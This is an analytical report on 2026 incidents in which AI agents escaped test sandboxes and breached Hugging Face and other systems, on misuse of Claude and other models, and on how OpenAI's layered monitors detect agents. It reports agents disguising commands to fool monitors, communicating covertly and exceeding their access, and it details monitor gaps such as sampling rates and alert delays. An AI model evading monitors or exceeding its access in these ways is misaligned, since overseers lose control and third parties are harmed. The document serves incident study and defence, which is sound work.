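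Only the first of these decisions was necessary for the test. A classifier that blocks hacking would distort a measurement of hacking ability, but a monitor that reviews the model's actions afterward would not affect the result. OpenAI now aims to monitor every task in which a model can use tools, and the replay described earlier suggests that such a monitor would have raised the alarm in time.

These agents tried to falsify the records that monitors rely on, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had developed a way to run one command while appearing to run another, and that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained at least one successful fake. All the fakes they saw were small in scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. But an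 intact log can still mislead a monitor if a command did something other than what it appeared to do. The agents discussed these tricks openly in their written reasoning, so a monitor with access to that reasoning could have caught them.

### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of them, Claude Mythos 5, created a malicious package for PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. The tests dated back to April. If the first break-in happened that month, the public learned of it three to four months later, although Anthropic may have found it and warned the organisation earlier.

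In June an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The agent's developer learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

The shortest delay was in an OpenAI incident that the company's monitors flagged within 15 minutes. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates it to 20 September. An agent in a training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run.

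The table omits incidents that agents caused in tests at Google and Meta because the timing of those incidents is unknown. It lists the three OpenAI episodes from June and July separately because different events led to their discovery.

| Incident (2026) | Act began | First available sign | Who noticed, and when | Affected party told | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over Artifactory | 26 June | Message board and internet access, 26 May | OpenAI's security tool, 27 June; responders found the full extent on 5 July | OpenAI was the victim; it told Artifactory's maker on 6 July | Overload on 4 July; OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July |
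| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Escape on 8 July, intrusion on 11 July | Internet access from the sandbox, 8 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | Hugging Face cut network access on 13 July; many agents had already stopped |
| OpenAI agents attack OpenAI's own systems | 9 July | Tampering with stored software, 9 July | OpenAI's security tool, 19 July | OpenAI was the victim | OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July |
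| Access to a Medicare portal | June | Unknown | The developer, August | 10 September | Unknown |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April or later | Unknown | Unknown; Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI agent gets past a DNS filter | 20 September | Unknown | OpenAI's monitors, within 15 minutes; a person, 3 minutes later | Unknown | OpenAI stopped the training run |

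### Where the time went

The longest delay in the Hugging Face case occurred because there was no monitor. Eleven and a half days passed between the agents' first access to the internet on 8 July and the alarm on 19 July. In September, with monitors running, the same delay was 15 minutes or less, about a thousandth as long. This comparison somewhat overstates the monitors' effect, because a single agent that contacts a chatbot may be much easier to catch than hundreds that hide their traffic, but that probably doesn't account for most of the difference.

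In July, OpenAI had more than 76 hours between the first internet access and the first leak of Hugging Face's settings. On 19 July, its responders took five and a half hours to stop the first run after an alarm. At that pace, an alarm at any time in the first 70 hours would have been early enough to protect Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had less time to respond. According to its timeline, a password with administrator rights over several clusters was stolen at 22:43 on 11 July, about 18 hours after the first leak and six and a half hours after the first command. If its team had also needed five and a half hours to respond, it would have had to raise the alarm within about 12 hours of the leak, or within an hour of the first command, to prevent the theft. A team that checked its logs only each morning could easily have missed that deadline.

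In June, the alarm came quickly, a day after the agents had taken control of Artifactory, but people looked at the evidence and let the run continue. OpenAI took the service offline eight days later, only after the agents had overloaded it. A faster monitor would have made no difference, because the delay came after the alarm. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most serious alarms, and responders are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

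Detection was also delayed because records went unread. The agents' messages had been in Artifactory since May, at first in plain text, and anyone at OpenAI with access could have read them. OpenAI studied them properly only after the attack, when it reviewed millions of past runs and found that some agents had been learning to communicate this way during training. Hugging Face's logs contained the evidence while the attack was happening, but nobody had put it together.

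In the Medicare case, both discovery and notification were slow. The developer took between one and three months to learn of the access, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. These are ranges because only the months of the access and its discovery are known. Until the developer told the government, the people who ran the portal did not know about the access, so they had no reason to check whether anyone had misused it. Legal reporting deadlines can shorten only the delay between discovery and notification.

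### What the cases leave out

Any list of incidents contains only those that somebody found. A list made in July would have left out the Medicare case, and other incidents from the same summer may still be undiscovered. The average delay in the known cases is probably lower than the true average, because the incidents that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face also left many traces. They overloaded one service, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and took thousands of actions a day. A single careful agent would have left far fewer traces. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack that Hugging Face noticed, agents in an unrelated research run used exposed Hugging Face passwords to create a file store on the site and a relay for web traffic. OpenAI's timeline lists this as the first time its agents are known to have written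 a file to an outside platform.

Most of the incidents arose in tests, often with safeguards off, so they don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to break into systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get. If this result holds up, it is reassuring for hosted models, but less so for open-weight models, because people can run them without safeguards, much as OpenAI did in its tests.

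None of the incidents caused catastrophic harm, but it isn't clear how much of this was due to detection. The agents had administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters for more than 30 hours before the company cut them off. They read five datasets containing solutions to cybersecurity tests, but Hugging Face found no harm to the models and datasets its customers use. The damage was probably limited more because of the agents' goals than because they were caught quickly, since an attacker who wanted to destroy data would have had plenty of time to try.

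Much of the evidence also comes from the companies involved. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI invited METR to investigate but wanted the analysis to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues put the official starting date at 26 June, though nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations, which could take weeks or months, to establish which safeguards were active and whether a developer's planned fixes address the cause.

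The most serious open question is what OpenAI knew. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, accuses the company of letting the tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). OpenAI's own report supports his accusation for the June run, which staff chose not to stop. OpenAI says it discovered the attack on Hugging Face itself on 20 July, but METR's investigation can't confirm or refute that because the question was outside its scope.

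### Whether these were ordinary security failures

Some security specialists see little in these events that is special to AI. Writers at noze argue that the most damaging step at Hugging Face depended on a shared account and two important keys, not on a newly discovered flaw. The account had far too many rights because of an old configuration error, and the company had left the keys where an intruder could read them. Many companies have similar weaknesses. Coverage of OpenAI's side has a similar emphasis. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or didn't act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) presents the breach as a failure to respond properly to an incident.

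Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, blames OpenAI's management for a foreseeable failure of governance, because OpenAI chose to build such a capable model and test it without its usual safeguards. If the sceptics are right, companies should take the familiar precautions of limiting what each account can do, keeping dangerous tests away from shared services, and stopping a run when an alarm sounds. The June alarm is good evidence for the sceptics' view, since existing tools caught the agents within a day.

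According to CyberScoop, OpenAI replies that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developer intended. No human attacker had planned the intrusion. During training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded agents for breaking out of their assigned tools when this helped them finish a task, and this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. OpenAI has an interest in this account, because people would more easily excuse an unprecedented failure than an ignored alarm. But METR's investigators also found that the agents shared discoveries and did things together that none of them could have done alone.

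The strongest evidence for OpenAI's view is that an ordinary security response failed to keep its agents off the internet. On 5 and 6 July, its responders closed the known flaw, cancelled the passwords and rebuilt the service, roughly as a good security team would after a break-in. This might have kept a human intruder out for weeks. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July with agents that had the same tendencies, and by six minutes past midnight one of them had found another way to the internet.

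Most of the agents' steps inside Hugging Face would have failed if its accounts had been set up properly, and its staff would then have had longer to connect the signals. noze quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." OpenAI spent the summer tightening its networks, but in September an agent again got out of a supposedly isolated environment there. This time a monitor caught it within minutes.

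## How deliberate misuse has been found by AI companies and by victims

OpenAI knew what task it had given the agent that its monitor caught in September. A company knows much less about its customers, who can lie about why they are making a request, split an attack into harmless-looking pieces or use somebody else's account. Anthropic has caught several such customers itself, but outsiders found two of the largest campaigns of the past year, apparently after the attackers had stolen data.

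### An espionage campaign that Anthropic caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, and reports a handful of successful intrusions.

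The hackers persuaded Claude to take part by pretending to work for security firms that were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or trying a password. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in through it, and the person in charge spent two to ten minutes.

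Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At peak times Claude carried out several operations per second, which no human hacker could do by hand. Anthropic therefore probably caught the hackers by their pattern of use, after their individual requests had gone through, but it doesn't say which signal led to the detection.

Anthropic's report also doesn't give the campaign's start date, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long detection took. After the first alarm, Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. In another of the report's examples, Claude needed two to six hours to copy a database and sort the contents, so one extra day of access allowed time for at least four such thefts.

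Banning an account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network. The hackers appear to have handed their access to other teams, who could have carried on without Claude. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations "as appropriate", and those warnings mattered as much as the bans because only the victims could remove the intruders.

Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. This slowed the hackers down because they had to check its claims.

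### Two campaigns that outsiders found

The attack on the Mexican government agencies ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026). Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, came across it while testing new ways to observe hackers online. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker had left evidence in public view, including long conversations with Claude. Gambit published its first account on 24 February, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. By then the attacker had taken 150 gigabytes of data.

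Early on, the attacker claimed to be looking for security flaws for a reward, but also asked Claude to delete logs. Claude objected that "specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags." The attacker stopped arguing and supplied a detailed plan instead. Claude then executed thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests.

A refusal blocks one request but protects nobody else unless the company also checks what the account does next. Anthropic told reporters it had investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. It did not mention any earlier alert from its own monitoring. OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to misuse its models and that the models had refused. Gambit disputes this, saying ChatGPT advised the hacker on how to move through networks and how likely the operation was to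 be detected.

The victims' statements are hard to reconcile with Gambit's. Mexican officials said in December that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, but it isn't clear that they meant this attack. The national electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had got into its systems. Either Gambit listed institutions that weren't breached, or some victims failed to detect the theft of their data. Gambit announced $61 million in funding on the day the story broke, so it had a reason to want attention. The bans by Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that somebody misused their models, but they don't show how much that person stole.

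A second startup, Straiker, found the campaign against Latin American financial companies. It attributes the attacks to CyberCartel, a group that has existed since at least 2012 and began using AI agents in recent months. On 24 September 2026, Straiker found a database of 4,493 records, including passwords, access keys and 903 account numbers, according to Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026). Straiker published its report on 21 October.

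SBS's *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹* describes how CyberCartel divided the work. An agent running on xAI's Grok gathered information about the targets, four Claude agents planned the attacks, and another Claude model directed the operation. If Claude refused a task, the system gave it to Kimi, and if Kimi refused, the system fell back on malware. Refusals therefore hindered the attackers little. They left records at each company, but none of the companies could see what happened after its own model refused.

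Straiker sent its findings to the AI companies the week before it published, roughly three weeks after it located the database. It may have needed that time to understand what it had found, but CyberCartel could keep using the models in the meantime. Anthropic quickly revoked the credential the attackers were using after it received the report, and xAI began an investigation. Straiker was still trying to reach Moonshot, Kimi's developer, according to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*.

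The headline of that article says the group stole details from over 400 institutions. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* explains that 400 is the number of institutions targeted, and that nobody has independently verified the findings for all of them. Straiker did not name the banks, so its account is hard to check. Straiker is a security company, and its chief executive used the occasion to say that businesses aren't prepared. But larger firms have found similar attacks in the region. Trend Micro has identified two campaigns in which AI agents drove intrusions into Latin American governments and financial organisations, and Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, tracks two more groups of AI-assisted attacks. Their work makes Straiker's general account more believable but doesn't support its figures.

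AI agents keep unusually full records, which helps investigators who get hold of them. CloudSEK, another security company, used an attacker's command history and agent transcripts to reconstruct a campaign against cryptocurrency businesses in July 2026. Where investigators might once have found a hacker's tools on an unprotected server, they may now also find the instructions, the agents' plans and the list of victims. But investigators usually find these records after the theft, and they rely on the attacker being careless, so their reports may miss hackers who protect their servers properly.

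### What Anthropic's own reports count

Anthropic has published more about misuse than most of its competitors. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says these cases aren't typical, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. An earlier analysis used a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Both collections include only people whom Anthropic caught, so neither can be used to calculate what share of misusers its monitors catch.

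Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. For most of the cyber cases in the September report, Anthropic doesn't say which of these provided the first lead. It does say that it found a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, and that its own investigations found several people who used Claude to design weapons.

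Some attackers hid their activity by using other customers' API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model and charge the cost to the key's owner. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

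Stolen keys weaken a monitor that adds up evidence about each account. The owner's ordinary work dilutes the suspicious requests, and any alarm points to the owner instead of the thief. But the owner also gets a bill for work that nobody in the company ordered. If owners checked their usage every day, a thief would have much less than three weeks to use a key.

Propaganda is easier to stop in time than data theft, because Anthropic can watch an operator write it and it does little harm until people read it. An intruder may take the data within hours of the first command. One French advertising agency used Claude for a network of about 70 fake news sites. By the time Anthropic intervened, the sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real readers had responded.

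### Biological research behind false identities

The September report also describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim they intended any harm. The report withholds their names, institutions and countries. It reports no attack or release of a pathogen, so the "damage" in these cases is the help Claude gave with research.

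In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research that could make a virus more dangerous, to be done at a military institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate, and it discovered a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' location and used a service that keeps no record of conversations, so the conversations couldn't be monitored after the fact.

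Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. The developers then changed the platform so that it sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Detection had worked, but the bans interrupted the research only briefly, if at all. Anthropic later saw Claude being used to edit the project's results.

The classifiers contributed less to the other four discoveries. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu viruses to mammals. Safeguards on the stronger models had confined this work to two weaker models, and Anthropic judges that those gave mostly clerical help. Another user, who reached Claude through a reseller with more than a dozen customers, had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifier allowed this because the stated purpose was to weaken a virus.

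In the two remaining cases, both about toxins, researchers worked largely without interference. Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop novices from making known biological weapons, but these researchers were experts studying new compounds. The company banned them in May 2026 for using Claude from unsupported regions. An expert who did the same work from a supported region might have kept their account.

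Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, as quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic is more cautious, seeing evidence of research with both peaceful and military uses by people linked to states that concern it, but no evidence that an attack is imminent. When it examined 30 days of activity by institutions with such links, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Weber may be right about some of the researchers, but the published details aren't enough to confirm it, because the same experiments could serve a vaccine programme.

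Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't judge intentions in technical work of this kind. It wants to verify users and their institutions, keep enough data to identify misuse, and reserve the most advanced biological help for trusted users. Part of the detection would then happen when somebody applies for access, long before any laboratory work. These measures wouldn't affect a researcher who uses another company's model instead.

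### How fast the attacks moved

CrowdStrike reports that criminal intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine. Attacks run by AI agents have been faster than this at some stages and much slower at others.

Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) gives a timeline of an intrusion investigated by the security company Kaspersky, part of a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in manually through a database server, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed a program controlled by a language model. Within two minutes, the program had set itself up to stay on the machine and examined its surroundings. It spent about the next five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it spread to other machines, stole passwords from several of them and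 exported a database, all in less than an hour.

The attackers had control of the network's administrator accounts three to four days after installing the program, which was nearly three weeks after breaking in. AI had sped up their work without shortening their waits. Staff who checked their logs once a day would have had many chances to notice the break-in, but if they noticed only when the attackers began to spread through the network, they would have had less than an hour to respond.

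In October 2026, several groups used ARTEX, a free program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several agents. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group, compromised a backup service run by the IT company ConnectWise. In some attacks, the group gained privileged access to a victim's cloud systems in under three hours. Most of its attempts failed, including more than 151,000 login attempts on 327 accounts between 10 and 14 October, or about 460 per account.

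Such attacks produce many failed logins, so even a simple rule that counts those failures should catch them. The rule would not catch an attacker who logs in with a stolen password. At a Greek government body, a different group, Vapor Panda, used authentication keys from a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, and nobody seems to have changed the keys in four years.

The group Vapor Panda began using ARTEX on 17 October and attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike published its findings on 29 October, so it had noticed the campaign within 12 days. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company confirmed activity inside nine organisations but estimated that the group had compromised about 140. The estimate is uncertain because it includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

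A person hacking by hand issues up to 40 commands an hour, according to CrowdStrike, whereas the AI hacking framework ARTEX could exceed 1,500. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google has recorded 27 events in 23 seconds. If a person takes three minutes to confirm an alarm, the agents may carry out dozens more steps in that time. However, people still chose the targets and gave instructions at important points, and Google's analysts say there is no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement.

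ARTEX also let one operator attack about 18 organisations a day. Each victim had to detect the attack on its own network, unless another victim or a security company warned it first. Shared warnings are therefore more useful against a campaign like this than against an attack on a single organisation. AI companies could do little to help, because Vapor Panda relied mainly on DeepSeek, and anyone can run DeepSeek's open-weight models without DeepSeek being able to monitor their use.

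All these measurements come from companies that sell security products and describe networks those companies could examine. Organisations without such protection may take much longer to notice an intruder. Vapor Panda's operator apparently expected this, and in one case told the agents to look for Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's sensor. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October by the time of its report. Part of that increase could come from investigators learning to recognise ARTEX.

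The table compares the main campaigns. It leaves out the biological cases, which involved no known attack.

| Campaign | Start | Discovery | Who found it | Damage by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Undisclosed | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic | A handful of about 30 targets breached |
| Mexican agencies | Late December 2025 | By 24 February 2026 | Gambit | 150 gigabytes stolen, including data on 195 million taxpayer records; some agencies deny a breach |
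| Activist with stolen keys | Spring 2026 | Undisclosed | Anthropic | At least 14 of 42 targets breached; 12–26 gigabytes of databases stolen |
| CyberCartel | "Recent months" before October 2026 | 24 September 2026, when Straiker found the database | Straiker | 4,493 records; number of breaches unknown |
| Storm-0940 | By 10 October 2026 | By 21 October 2026 | Microsoft published the findings | ConnectWise's backup service compromised; most other attempts failed |
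| Vapor Panda | 17 October 2026 | By 29 October 2026 | CrowdStrike | Nine breaches confirmed, about 140 estimated |

### Whether there is less time to patch

Once a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then look for customers who haven't installed it. AI should make this quicker. Last year, hackers on underground forums claimed to have used HexStrike, another AI hacking program, against flaws in Citrix NetScaler network equipment within hours of their disclosure. Forum boasts are weak evidence, but these are consistent with what AI agents can now do.

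Organisations that were already careful would lose most from faster attacks, because installing fixes quickly would no longer keep them safe. Suppose attackers used to need five days to exploit a published flaw and now need a few hours. An organisation that installs fixes after four days used to be safe, but is now exposed for almost all of that time. One that takes 14 days was already exposed for nine of them, and is now exposed for nearly all 14.

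If attackers find a security flaw first, there is no fix to install. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that had Claude search network equipment for flaws around the clock. One of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. Defenders can run the same searches on their own products, and after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, security teams hurried to deal with thousands of flaws the model had found. These discoveries help defenders only after they have written fixes and their customers have installed them.

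It's unclear from the October campaigns how much less time defenders now have to patch, because many of the attacks used guessed passwords or old keys. Anthropic also says the operations it stopped relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and equipment nobody had updated. For many victims, replacing old passwords and keys would have helped more than patching faster.

Antivirus signatures, which recognise known malicious files, are losing value for a similar reason. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer recognised it. A defender can still detect what the malware does, such as copying a whole mailbox, because the attacker can't change that without defeating the purpose of the attack.

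### What AI can do for investigators

Defenders can also use language models to read their records. Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from GTG-1002, and Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the July attack. In both cases, investigators used AI for much of the reading after somebody had become suspicious, when they knew roughly what to look for.

Finding an attack in progress is harder. A language model sorted Hugging Face's security signals in July but did not prevent the delay there. AI can reduce the hours that analysts spend on each alarm, but it doesn't change the base rate of attacks, and a model that exaggerates may add false alarms. In its reports to the GTG-1002 hackers, Claude presented public information as important secrets it had found. A model helping an investigator could make the same kind of mistake about an intruder.

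### When a company knows and the police do not

Sometimes a company detects a danger but doesn't warn the authorities in time. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools and staff identified a ChatGPT user whose conversations involved gun violence. OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack.

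A faster or more sensitive monitor would not have helped, because OpenAI had found the account almost eight months earlier. In the Mexican case, detection itself probably failed, because neither AI company is known to have warned the agencies before Gambit contacted that company. CyberCartel involved both problems, since the AI companies did not stop the group on their own and the firm that had found the database then took about three weeks to tell them.

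No one can know whether the police could have prevented the shooting. A report from OpenAI would have described disturbing conversations, with no date or target that the company considered credible. If companies reported every such user, nearly all the reports would concern people who would never kill anyone, such as those writing fiction, venting anger or asking for help. Officers would need other evidence, such as access to guns or earlier threats, to decide which reports to follow up first.

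## Monitors inside AI services: how they work and how they test

OpenAI's staff could consider calling the Canadian police only because automated tools had first picked out one account among a great many. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a detailed description of a similar system. It monitors OpenAI's most capable models, not its customers, for misalignment, such as deceiving people, acting without permission or manipulating a test. Many of its methods also work against misuse by customers.

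### OpenAI's four layers

The system has four layers. According to Diario TI (2026), the early layers use little computing power, and the later ones use more but examine only what the early ones pass on.

The first layer consists of activation probes. As a language model processes text, it turns each piece of a word into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them many times on the way to choosing its next word. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

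score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The probe flags the text if the score passes a threshold. Engineers set the weights by training the probe on activations from examples of concerning and harmless behaviour. The model already computes these activations, so a probe adds very little computation, whereas a second language model would have to process the whole text again.

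OpenAI has set its probes to catch as many concerning cases as possible, even though this produces more false alarms. It is still studying whether the probes recognise new kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the next layer.

Suppose the probes examine 100,000 stretches of activity and flag 10,000. The second layer then reads those 10,000 and a random 4,500 of the rest. If the probes overlook a new kind of bad behaviour, each instance has a 5% chance of being in the sample. The behaviour has to occur 14 times for the second layer to have a better than even chance of reading an example, and 45 times for a 90% chance. The sample is therefore useful for discovering bad behaviour that a model repeats, but it has only a 5% chance of including a single catastrophic act that the probes overlook.

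The second layer is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. According to NDTV Profit, some activity goes straight to this reviewer without passing the probes. This includes reinforcement learning of the most advanced models, in which a model is rewarded for good results on tasks, and the use of Codex, the coding agent, inside OpenAI. The reviewer checks both at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up context space. Since one turn can last a long time, OpenAI intends to check at least every 30 minutes.

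If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent takes over as the third layer. It can read the monitored agent's full history, look up the purpose of the test, and examine the evidence by running code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses two investigators. The security investigator looks for events that may need somebody to step in, such as an escape from a sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study, even if it isn't urgent.

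For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other technical records before deciding whether to alert a person. This helps because a transcript can mislead. For example, an agent might report that it had only read a local file when the network log shows a connection to an outside server. An investigator with both records could spot the contradiction, even if the agent's reasoning never mentioned the connection.

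### From an alert to a person

The most urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. But too many alerts are false for OpenAI to wake people for all of them, so only alerts about the training of the most advanced models can wake a responder at any hour. For most other activity, OpenAI notifies responders only during working hours, and it has switched these notifications off for internal Codex use.

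An alert at seven on a Friday evening could therefore wait 62 hours, until nine on Monday morning. That delay may be acceptable if an agent has exaggerated its test results, but not if it is breaking into another company's systems. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

The monitoring is also expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that it adds about 20% to OpenAI's computing during development, or roughly one computer for monitoring for every five that train and run the models. A smaller developer might find this hard to afford.

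### What changed after March 2026

The system OpenAI described in March 2026 was much narrower. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that a monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviewed tens of millions of interactions with the coding agents that employees used. The monitor read whole sessions in the background after they had ended.

In a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, someone who worked on the system writes that OpenAI checked every session several times with different monitors, including older models. A newer monitor is better at assessing complicated work, but an older one may make different mistakes, so a combination can catch more than either alone. The most common problem was agents focusing excessively on finishing their task or appearing to have finished it.

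The greatest weakness of the March system was its coverage, since the July attack began in research tests that it did not monitor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the attack, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

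The October system covers every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal Codex use. It also covers most work with models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models wherever its staff used them with tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

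OpenAI no longer relies on any one safeguard to contain a model. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. The monitors are meant to catch whatever gets past these safeguards. During training, when OpenAI is less sure that a model is aligned, it relies more on the sandbox and the monitors.

### How much the replay proves

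OpenAI's best-known evidence for the new system comes from a replay of the July attack. In the replay, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its responders could have stopped the agents with this warning, according to The Tribune.

The 30-hour figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own timeline, which puts more than 76 hours between the first internet access on 8 July and the first leak of Hugging Face's settings. But the same timeline has the agents running commands on a third party's server about 32 hours after the replayed alarm. OpenAI may have counted to that point, which would make its claim cautious.

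A more serious limitation is that OpenAI knew what the monitors had to find. Its engineers had studied the attack for weeks before they published the result. Even if they did not adjust the monitors to this case, they built them using what they had learned from it. A new attack might involve a single inconspicuous agent, or a method that leaves different traces.

One success is also very little evidence about recall, because a monitor that catches half of all escapes would pass a single test half the time. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's recall is at least 90%, OpenAI would need it to catch 29 out of 29 escapes that are representative of future ones, and nobody has a collection of 29 such incidents.

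The replay also can't show how many false alarms the monitors would raise in an ordinary week, or whether people would act on a real one. In June, OpenAI's staff investigated a real alarm and let the test continue.

OpenAI claims in its technical report on the attack that the safeguards in its public products would also have recognised the agents' activity as unsafe. If this is right, OpenAI could have caught the agents with safeguards it already had. But this is another judgement about a known attack, made by the company that was attacked. The alarm in September, 15 minutes after an agent got past a DNS filter, is better evidence because it came from monitors that were running during a new event.

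OpenAI also tests its monitors on other recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts. Monitors based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than those using two sister models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI concedes that Sol had an advantage because engineers had written the monitor's instructions with Sol in mind. It did not publish the detection rates with its description, so outsiders cannot work out how many threats the system would miss.

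### What outside testers found

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test an earlier version of the system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor.

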